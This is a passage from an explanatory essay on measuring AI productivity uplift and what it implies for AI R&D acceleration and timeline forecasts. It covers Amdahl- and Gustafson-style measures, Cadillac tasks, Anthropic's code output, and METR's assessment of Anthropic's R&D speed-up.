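Amdahl's law also assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work. Someone who can code four times faster will probably write more code rather than stop work after five hours. John Gustafson raised a similar objection in 1988: people with more processors tend to tackle larger problems. He started from the work people do on the faster machine and calculated how long it would take on the slower one. This gives a larger speedup than Amdahl's calculation, and studies of AI can differ for the same reason.

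### Three measures of uplift

In a May 2026 note for METR, Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill distinguished three kinds of uplift. The first is uplift on "old tasks", the ones a person would do on a typical day without AI. The second is uplift on "new tasks", the ones they choose once AI is available, including those they still do by hand. The third is the uplift in value when people can choose their tasks freely both with and without AI.

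Suppose the person in the example still spends four hours on each activity after getting AI. They now write as much code in four hours as they used to in 16, and attend as many meetings as before.

| Measure | What it compares | Calculation | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | Time for the old day's work, without and with AI | (4 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 8/5 | 1.6 |
| Value | Value of a day's work, with and without AI | √(16 × 4) / √(4 × 4) = 8/4 | 2 |
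| New tasks | Time for the new day's work, without and with AI | (16 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 20/8 | 2.5 |

Amdahl's formula gives the first figure and Gustafson's gives the last. The middle one requires an assumption about how coding and meetings combine to produce value. The table uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, with equal shares for the two activities:

value = code^½ × meetings^½

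With this function, splitting the day evenly is best however fast coding becomes, and a fourfold increase in code doubles value, since the square root of 4 is 2.

All three figures are for the same person using the same tool, and the gaps between them grow as AI gets faster. If AI made coding 20 times faster, uplift would be 1.9 on old tasks, 4.5 in value and 10.5 on new tasks.

This explains some of the disagreement between productivity studies. METR's first trial probably came close to measuring uplift on old tasks, because AI had not yet changed much of what its developers chose to do. METR's transcript study came closer to measuring uplift on new tasks.

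### Why value lies between the other two

Under some simplifying assumptions, the three measures always have the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

The first half holds because, with AI, the person could do 1.6 times as much of everything they did before in the same eight hours. If they choose a different mix, it must be worth at least as much, so value rises by a factor of at least 1.6.

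The second half of the argument starts from the workday with AI. That day's work would take 20 hours without AI, so before AI the person could have done 40% of it in eight hours. They chose other work instead, which must have been worth at least 40% as much as the new day's work. The value of a day's work can therefore have risen by a factor of at most 2.5.

Economists have long used this reasoning to measure the cost of living. A. A. Konüs showed in 1924 that the true change lies between two price indices, one based on what people bought before prices changed and the other on what they bought afterwards.

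Where value falls in the range depends on how well one kind of work can replace another. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, gives a formula that uses the elasticity of substitution, ε, which is higher when the two are more interchangeable:

uplift in value = ((1 − *f*) + *f* × *s*^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

For the example, with *f* at one half and *s* at 4, it gives these results:

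| Elasticity | Hours spent coding after AI | Old tasks | Value | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Unlimited (interchangeable) | 8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Amdahl's law gives the smallest gain in value in this table. It applies exactly when every extra piece of code requires a matching amount of meeting time. If the person can skip some meetings and code instead, the gain can exceed Amdahl's limit of 2.

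The inequality depends on people choosing the most valuable tasks and knowing how much AI helps with each. The developers in METR's first trial misjudged how much AI helped them. People may also use AI on a task just to learn the tool. METR accepts in its note that such problems could reverse the inequality.

The proof also assumes that value is homogeneous of degree one, meaning that doubling the amount of every task doubles the total value. This is often untrue, since a team that receives twice as many reports and features may not be twice as well off. If value grew only with the square root of the amount of work, it would rise by a factor of √2, or about 1.41, in the example. That is less than the uplift of 1.6 on old tasks, so the inequality would fail.

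The philosopher Toby Ord criticized Cunningham and Whitfill's assumptions about utility functions (formulas for how much someone values different combinations of things), according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI. Cunningham and Whitfill acknowledged simplifying, but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions.

The mathematics largely supports their reply. In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) also define uplift in value as how much longer a person would need to produce the same value without AI. In the square-root example the answer is still 2, which is back inside the range. They also prove that, for people who value every spare hour equally, the gain in value is at least the hours saved on old tasks and at most the hours saved on new tasks. The ordering is therefore fairly robust, but any single figure for value,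 such as the 2 in the example, depends on the formula.

### Cadillac tasks

When people take on a big job only because AI makes it much quicker, the uplift on that new task can be far larger than the uplift in value. Cunningham and Whitfill call these jobs Cadillac tasks. The name comes from Cunningham's draft, which compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota. A Toyota buyer who switches gets a better car but gains less than the full difference between the old prices.

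One of the two economists started building personal apps with Claude Code when Claude Opus 4.5 became able to produce a working app in one attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like a huge gain. But he had built almost no apps before, even after Cursor and Claude Opus 4 had made building them easier. Cunningham and Whitfill take this as evidence that the apps were not worth much to him.

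When someone turns down a job because it would take too long, the job is worth less to them than the other work they could do in that time. Suppose an app would take 100 hours to build by hand, 20 hours with an older assistant and one hour with a new one, and someone builds it only once they have the new one. The app is then worth at least one hour of their other work, but less than 20. A calculation of uplift on new tasks would still count it as 100 hours of work.

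A small amount of such work can greatly raise a person's apparent productivity. Cunningham gives the example of someone who spends five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would take eight hours by hand. They seem to be doing 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day. But if they would never have spent a whole day on a review, their output has less than doubled and may have barely changed.

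Cadillac tasks can therefore make people feel many times faster while their output grows little. Cunningham and Whitfill think this partly explains why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive while economic growth remains modest. They suspect that Cadillac tasks are common, but they offer only a few examples as evidence. Economic growth is also an imperfect comparison, because national statistics would not count the value of an app that someone builds for their own use.

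Tasks that people take on only because AI is available can still be valuable. In April 2026, Anthropic used Claude to make more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in its programming interface by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. The company had not thought it worth four years of someone's time, but it could easily have been worth several months.

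The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. In 2025, Tamkin and McCrory of Anthropic estimated that Claude's chatbot raises productivity by about 17%. They calculated that people used it for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for those tasks by 80%. METR's note argues that 17% is probably too high. For example, people may now translate paragraphs they would once have left untranslated, so the 80% saving may not apply to all the translation they did before.

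Windfall Trust finds METR's objection unconvincing because chatbots can do a translation from start to finish and the job categories in the estimate are already narrow. But the objection depends on whether people use AI to translate things they would not have translated by hand, not on whether AI can do the whole translation.

### Eight times as much code at Anthropic

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day as they had in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May. The company called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

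Anthropic also polled 130 members of its research teams in March. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then the company's strongest model, as they would have without AI. The question was about projects they would have worked on anyway, which should have excluded Cadillac tasks, but Anthropic still expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

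In July 2026, Kwa estimated what eight times as much code would imply for a researcher's total output. He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, that new code was as useful per line as old code, and that AI did not help with anything else. With a Cobb-Douglas function,

researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83

Kwa defines this as serial uplift, meaning that AI is as useful as making every researcher work 2.83 times faster at everything they do. This is a stronger claim than saying AI does the work of 1.83 additional people per researcher, because doubling everyone's speed is worth more than doubling the number of staff.

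The estimate hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other:

| Elasticity | Coding speedup per hour | Share of time spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If more code is of little use without more of the other work, researchers will spend less of their time coding. They can then produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will code for most of the day, so a much smaller speedup is enough to produce eight times as much. In both cases, the effects of the speedup and the change in coding time nearly cancel out.

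This stability is partly a coincidence. Kwa shows that the effect of elasticity is smallest when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4 (*e*²), which is close to 8. If engineers merged 20 times as much code, changing the elasticity from 0.5 to 2 would raise the estimated uplift from 3.4 to 6.0. The formula will therefore become less informative if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

The estimate also depends heavily on how much of their time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median answer when he asked people, but he says he is very uncertain about it. With a Cobb-Douglas function and the other assumptions unchanged, a share of 30% would give an uplift of 1.9, and a share of 70% would give 4.3. Any share below one third would give an uplift below 2.

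AI probably speeds up work on routine code more than work on code where a mistake would have serious consequences. Kwa also tried a version of the model in which the speedup depends on the type of code. For example, routine code becomes 22.6 times faster to write, and high-stakes code only 2.8 times faster. Across the mixes of code he considers plausible, he estimated an uplift between 2.33 and 2.66.

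### How the estimate could be too high

Kwa sees three plausible ways in which the real uplift at Anthropic could be below 2. One is that AI writes more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their finished pull requests added 1.22 to 2.57 times as many lines when AI was allowed. Kwa's rough central estimate for Anthropic is 1.83 times as many lines for the same work, which is close to the middle of that range on a log scale. If that estimate is right, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4, and his model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

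Kwa doubts that wordiness accounts for more than about half of the increase. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of it. It then rose to 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times the next quarter, and he has not heard that the newer models are much wordier. But he notes that researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, which could let it become more bloated.

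Another possibility is that much of the extra code is barely useful. METR's staff have used AI to build a diagram of the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method for one quick check. Both were luxuries that added code but contributed little to the research.

The model already accounts for some of this, because each extra line in it is worth less than the one before. Kwa also argues that such code can't be worthless. If someone spends an hour with AI on code that would take 25 hours by hand, they give up an hour of other work. The code should therefore be worth at least a twenty-fifth of what they would produce in 25 hours of core coding.

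That argument fails if researchers allocate their time poorly, which is Kwa's third concern. They may write more code because coding with AI is fun or because their employer encourages it. The model estimates the value of code from the time people choose to spend on it, so it would overstate the research value of this extra code.

These problems could add up. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agrees that an uplift of 2 is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too much on a single measure. Rush suggests that if code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase may be nearer 2.5 than 8. The Cobb-Douglas estimate would then be about 1.6. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

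Kwa still thinks an uplift above 2 is likely and considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. The true figure could also be higher, because he assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times faster, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Anthropic could narrow the range by publishing how much time its researchers spent coding before and after they had agents, and how much of the new code they use.

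### More than a day's work in a day

Epoch AI measured the output of the engineers who build OpenAI's Codex in hours of work instead of lines of code, using Codex's public repository. For each merged pull request, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the code would need to make the same change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and added up the hours for each of 41 core contributors on each day they worked on the code.

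| Quarter | Days of work studied | Share estimated at 12 hours or more | Share estimated at 24 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

By spring 2026, the work produced on about 8% of days would have taken a person more than 24 hours by hand, compared with 2% of days in spring 2025. The 2% represents only two days, but the increase since late 2025 is based on much more data.

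Estimating hours reduces the problem of wordy code, because Epoch told the models to consider a change's difficulty as well as its length. But it does not remove the problem of Cadillac tasks. Epoch describes its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently. In Cunningham and Whitfill's terms, the estimates are closer to uplift on new tasks than to uplift in value.

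The hour estimates are also rough. On a typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. Epoch dated work by when engineers saved their changes, so several days of work could appear as one if someone saved it all at the end. This could explain some of the extreme days, but it would explain the increase only if engineers had begun saving their work less often.

The results describe only the most productive days. On three quarters of the days in spring 2026, the estimated work came to less than 12 hours. The data omit how long the engineers worked and any work that never became a merged change, such as planning and reviewing colleagues' code. Even for engineers at a leading AI company, these figures cannot be converted directly into an uplift for the whole job.

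### Faster researchers and faster research

Making researchers faster does not speed up AI research by the same factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote in April 2026, uses the rough formula

speed of research = labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Labour here means the serial uplift of the staff. If it quadruples while computing power stays the same, research becomes about 2.1 times faster. Greenblatt also attributes a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not directly affect. The table applies his formula to several estimates of uplift:

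| Researcher uplift | Speed of AI research | Speed of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Greenblatt's guess for Anthropic in April) | 1.27 | 1.18 |
| 2.5 (Kwa's central estimate) | 1.66 | 1.44 |
| 2.83 (Kwa's simple model) | 1.77 | 1.51 |
| 4 (the median answer in Anthropic's poll) | 2.14 | 1.76 |

Doubling the speed of research would require an uplift of 3.5, and doubling the speed of AI progress would require about 5.3. These thresholds could reconcile Kwa's estimate with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa thinks the estimate and the statement probably measure different things, though Anthropic has not published how it reached its conclusion.

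Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and considers a labour exponent anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, an uplift of 2.83 would make research between 1.4 and 2.1 times faster.

The formula also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by designing experiments more carefully or testing ideas on smaller models. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far this is possible, using changes in the ratio of computing power to staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

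Whitfill and Wu's estimate depended on how they measured computing power. When they counted total computing power, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58, so labour could replace computing power fairly easily. But experiments near the scale of the best models became more expensive as those models grew. When they counted how many such experiments a company could afford, the elasticity was about zero.

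With Greenblatt's weights and fixed computing power, an uplift of 2.83 would make research about 1.9 times faster if the elasticity is 2.58, but no faster if it is zero. The data cannot show which elasticity is right, because they include only 27 yearly observations and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company used a third as much computing power for research as for training.

More computing power can also speed up research without any help from AI. Kwa notes that computing power is tripling every year, which would make research about 1.6 times faster each year under Greenblatt's formula. Faster progress at an AI company therefore does not by itself show that AI has made its researchers more productive.

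In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI progress could keep accelerating without more staff or computing power only if each one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, raised research productivity by at least 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual increase since the launch of coding agents is 9%, though they think it has been rising. The 9% is based on the uplift engineers report, so it would be too high if engineers were counting time saved on Cadillac tasks.

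## What forecasters should infer from the mismatch

Forecasters must decide how the mismatch between benchmark and field results should change their estimates of when AI will be able to do a given kind of work. AI's ability on real work may trail the benchmark by a fixed number of months, or it may be improving more slowly and so fall further behind every year. These possibilities lead to very different forecasts, but forecasters can't tell them apart from a single comparison of benchmark and field results.

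### A fixed delay or a widening gap

Suppose AI's time horizon on real work is always one tenth of its horizon on the benchmark. The real-work horizon then reaches today's benchmark level once both have grown tenfold. The mismatch is a delay, and its length is

delay = doubling time × log₂(gap)

A tenfold gap takes 3.32 doublings to make up. The table compares the old seven-month doubling time with the 3.6 months that METR reported in November 2026:

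| Gap between benchmark and real work | Delay at 3.6 months per doubling | Delay at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 5 months | 9 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 23 months |
| 50-fold | 20 months | 40 months |

The faster AI improves, the less a given gap matters. The delays would lengthen again if progress slowed. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power, but METR's November figure doesn't show one yet.

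Now suppose that the real-work horizon grows at half the rate, doubling every 7.2 months while the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6. In a year, the benchmark horizon grows about 10.1-fold and the real-work horizon about 3.2-fold. A gap that starts at tenfold becomes

10 × 10.1 / 3.2 ≈ 32-fold

After two years it is about 100-fold. The next table starts from a benchmark horizon of 27 hours in November 2026 and shows when AI would reach 167 hours, or one working month:

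| Kind of work | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark tasks | 9.5 months | September 2027 |
| Real work, with a constant tenfold gap | 21 months | September 2028 |
| Real work, with a tenfold gap and half the growth rate | 43 months | June 2030 |

### Which hypothesis the evidence favours

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports the view that the gap is small and fairly constant. It estimates that AI's horizon is two to three times shorter on randomly selected internal tasks at AI companies than on METR's suite, a delay of about four to six months at the current pace, and that the difference is not growing rapidly. These estimates are an informed judgement rather than a series of measurements. METR also found similar progress on messier and tidier benchmark tasks, although none of those tasks was very messy.

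OpenAI's records of its own coding agents suggest that the gap widens more slowly than the half-rate assumption implies. The agents' 50% point rose from about 50 minutes in March 2026 to 2.2 hours in October, doubling about every five months. If that continued while the benchmark horizon doubled every 3.6 months, the gap would roughly double each year rather than triple. However, a shift towards harder tasks could have hidden some of the agents' improvement.

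AI time horizons can also differ between kinds of software work by much more than forecasters expect. Redwood Research's post puts the horizon on tasks that are easy and cheap to verify at around 20 times the horizon on METR's suite, when its author had expected a factor of about four. If those tasks were the benchmark, the horizon on internal company work would be 40 to 60 times shorter than the benchmark horizon, instead of two or three times shorter as it is with METR's suite.

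For software work at AI companies, this evidence fits a delay, perhaps one that widens somewhat, better than growth at half the rate. There is much less evidence about work that is hard to grade. Progress there could happen at quite a different rate, so forecasters should allow for a wider range of dates.

### Comparing results from different dates

METR described the 19% slowdown as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in a specific setting, though people sometimes cite it as evidence about the latest models. Between the trial and November 2026, the best benchmark horizon grew from about an hour to 27 hours. If the real-work horizon stayed at a tenth of the benchmark horizon, it would have grown from about 6 minutes to 2.7 hours. The slowdown and the 27-hour horizon could both be correct because they describe different systems.

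Forecasters can also make the opposite error by concluding from a 27-hour horizon in 2026 that the trial was wrong about the tools of early 2025. To measure the gap between benchmarks and field studies, they need a result from each for models of about the same age.

An older trial can still be a useful starting point for a trend, and it may help to know which way earlier forecasts went wrong. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have strong records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts also expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The experts who predicted the result of METR's first trial made the opposite mistake, expecting large time savings. Forecasters can overestimate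 how much today's tools help and still underestimate how quickly they will improve.

### Forecasts built on time horizons

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Its main forecasting tool, introduced in *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicts milestones such as the Automated Coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

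The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. Effective compute combines training compute with software efficiency, so a company can increase it by buying more chips or finding better algorithms. In December 2025, the model put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model. By April 2026, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

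*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described "huge weaknesses" in this use of time horizons. Nobody knows how long a horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether each doubling of the horizon should take less effective compute than the one before.

The second disagreement can move a forecast by decades. To see why, suppose that an Automated Coder needs a horizon 13 doublings beyond 27 hours, which is about 110 years of full-time work. The next doubling takes 3.6 months, and later ones take the same time, less or more:

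| Each later doubling takes | Total time for 13 doublings | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 27 months | February 2029 |
| The same time | 47 months | October 2030 |
| 10% more time than the last | 88 months | March 2034 |

In the first row, the doubling times add up to less than 36 months however many doublings there are, so even an infinite horizon would arrive by late 2029. A small difference in the recent trend, well within the measurement error, can therefore change the forecast completely.

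The AI Futures Model has a parameter for this, the doubling difficulty growth factor. In his February 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa reported that changing it could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The range is wider than in the table partly because the model counts doublings in effective compute, not in months. It assumes growth in computing power slows after about 2030, so any doublings still needed then take much longer.

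### Adding coding uplift

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses AI companies' revenue, and the other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up those companies' software engineers. The group gave uplift the most weight because it is easier to say what uplift an Automated Coder would provide than what time horizon it would have.

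The simplest version of the uplift method has three inputs. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, since an uplift of one means that AI gives no help:

months left = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. The first row of this table uses those figures, and each of the others changes one of them:

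| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months left | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The 32 figure is the median from the full AI Futures Model. The 1.04 figure comes from the new recruits in METR's second trial, and Kokotajlo treats it as something like a lower bound because of the trial's selection effects. This is reasonable because the tools have also improved since the trial.

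The doubling time is harder to support. It comes mainly from surveys of Anthropic's staff, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 in September 2025 to 4 in April 2026. Uplift minus one grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to about 3.5 months because the model in the second survey was unusually strong for its date. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months also reflects other researchers' views.

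The group argues that staff probably exaggerate, but that this would distort the trend only if they now exaggerate more. That is too optimistic when uplift is close to one. If the true figure in September 2025 was 1.1 instead of 1.25, then uplift minus one grew thirtyfold by April rather than twelvefold. The September figure was also a median among heavy users of Claude Code, while the April figure was a geometric mean from a later survey. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's survey of model use for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

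Revenue is easier to measure, and it has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. But it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company devotes to serving customers.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Kokotajlo found somewhat reassuring. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent forecasts would be, because the same people chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledges that it may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

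### Kwa's simpler model

Kwa tried to avoid time horizons in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. His model has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. It assumes that AI can do a share *f* of AI research tasks almost instantly and that people do the rest, so uplift equals the limit from Amdahl's law, 1 / (1 − *f*).

Kwa assumed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which means an uplift of 1.33 to 2. As effective compute grows, *f* follows an S-shaped curve towards 100% but never reaches it. Software efficiency, *S*, grows at the rate

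d*S*/d*t* = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1−β)

*L* is human labour and *C* is computing power. The exponents α and ζ set how much each contributes, and the higher β is, the faster further improvements become harder to find. The equations form a loop in which automation speeds up research, research makes the software more efficient, and greater efficiency allows more automation.

In Kwa's model, the median date for 99% automation was 2032. The date depended most on β and on how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Kwa thought that going from 50% to 73% automation would require a 4.5-fold to 67-fold increase in efficiency. He built the model in about 15 hours and puts little weight on the exact date, but he argues that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it.

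A forecast that leaves out time horizons doesn't depend on the parameter that moved the other forecast from 2028 to 2049. Kwa argued that even rough estimates of uplift could give "much tighter confidence intervals". Other forecasters doubted this because there was little evidence about current uplift or how fast it was growing.

A simple calculation supports the doubters, at least for early 2026. Suppose that uplift was 1.25 in January 2025, so that AI could do 20% of the tasks, and that the log-odds of automation, ln(*f* / (1 − *f*)), rise by the same amount every year. Kwa's own range for January 2026 then gives these dates:

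| Uplift in January 2026 | Share of tasks automated | Date of 99% automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 25% | 2045 |
| 1.6 | 37.5% | 2031 |
| 2 | 50% | 2029 |

Kwa's full model would make the latest date earlier, because computing power and automation both speed up research, but a modest disagreement about uplift in one year still moves this forecast by 16 years, almost as much as the disputed time-horizon parameter does. More measurements at different dates would narrow the range. Uplift is closer to what these forecasters want to know, but the AI Futures Project accepts that time horizons are easier to measure.

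### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave forecasters a different kind of evidence, gathered from inside the company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at METR worked on the assessment for over eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models.

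METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9.

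METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

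Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR states that it removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers speed up. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure how to combine it.

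METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What a doubling would imply

Ryan Greenblatt's rough formula for Redwood Research implies that AI would have to make researchers about 5.3 times faster to double the speed of AI progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) gives a higher figure. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

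Cotra estimates that algorithms must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and computing power for experiments does not grow faster, labour uplift must be the square of that, or four to nine. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so uplift must keep growing to maintain the faster pace. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten, close to the twelve that Anthropic's staff informally report.

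That is far above the 2.5 that Kwa considered a reasonable central estimate in July. Uplift may have grown very quickly since then, but some of the difference comes from the formulas and from uncertainty about the acceleration itself. The next table applies Greenblatt's formula to speeds from METR's analyses. The 80% is METR's guess, and the 50% is a more sceptical assumption:

| Measured speed of progress | Share of the acceleration due to AI | Speed with AI's contribution alone | Researcher uplift needed |
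|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 50% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| 2.9 | 80% | 2.5 | 8.7 |

The AI Futures Project also reads METR's result as a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that even their model's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, put the probability of such an acceleration below 4% for November 2026.

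The forecasters now all expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development substantially. This milestone means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster of the group, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both milestones are more demanding than the Automated Coder, so the new dates are not directly comparable with the old medians for coding.

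Several methods contributed to the new forecast. Extending the trend in self-reported labour uplift gives mid-2028. A simple extrapolation of research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, gives July or September 2027. The simulations from the group's full model that match a 1.7-fold acceleration give a median of February 2027. That early date deserves less weight than the others. If fewer than one simulation in 25 matches the present, the model is probably wrong somewhere, and the few that match may do so for the wrong reasons.

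The group's assessment of its own scenario also changed abruptly. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and they later raised this to 75%. In August, uplift was further behind schedule than the other measures. By November, the group put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. Most of that reversal comes from new evidence about a quantity that was always hard to measure, which is another reason to doubt that uplift can support narrow forecasts.

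### How a sceptic could read the assessment

The result depends on which models the analysis includes. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the improvement since then. METR also considered that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do.

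The data from public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that this reading, with the jump at Mythos Preview, was once reasonable, but argues that the unreleased models in METR's analysis rule it out. The scores of those models matter a great deal to forecasters, because extending the faster trend after a single jump would predict too much progress.

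Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size. The Epoch Capabilities Index assumes that as a model's ability rises, its score on every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. On that curve, going from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of ability, and going from 27% to 88% counts as three. The assumption makes those intervals comparable, but nobody has shown that each unit represents the same gain in real ability.

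Lewis considers the exact shape of the curve fairly minor. He worries more that researchers design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If newer benchmarks cover narrower ranges of ability, the index can show fast progress when real progress is slow, and the reverse can happen too. Time horizons have the same problem. If an extra hour of horizon always meant the same gain in ability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all earlier progress.

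Lewis wrote in August, before METR's assessment, but his argument applies to it. "Twice as fast" refers to how quickly scores rose on one index, which does not mean that AI became useful at work twice as fast, especially since much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The objection is weaker because METR also had interviews and internal data, although readers cannot see most of that evidence.

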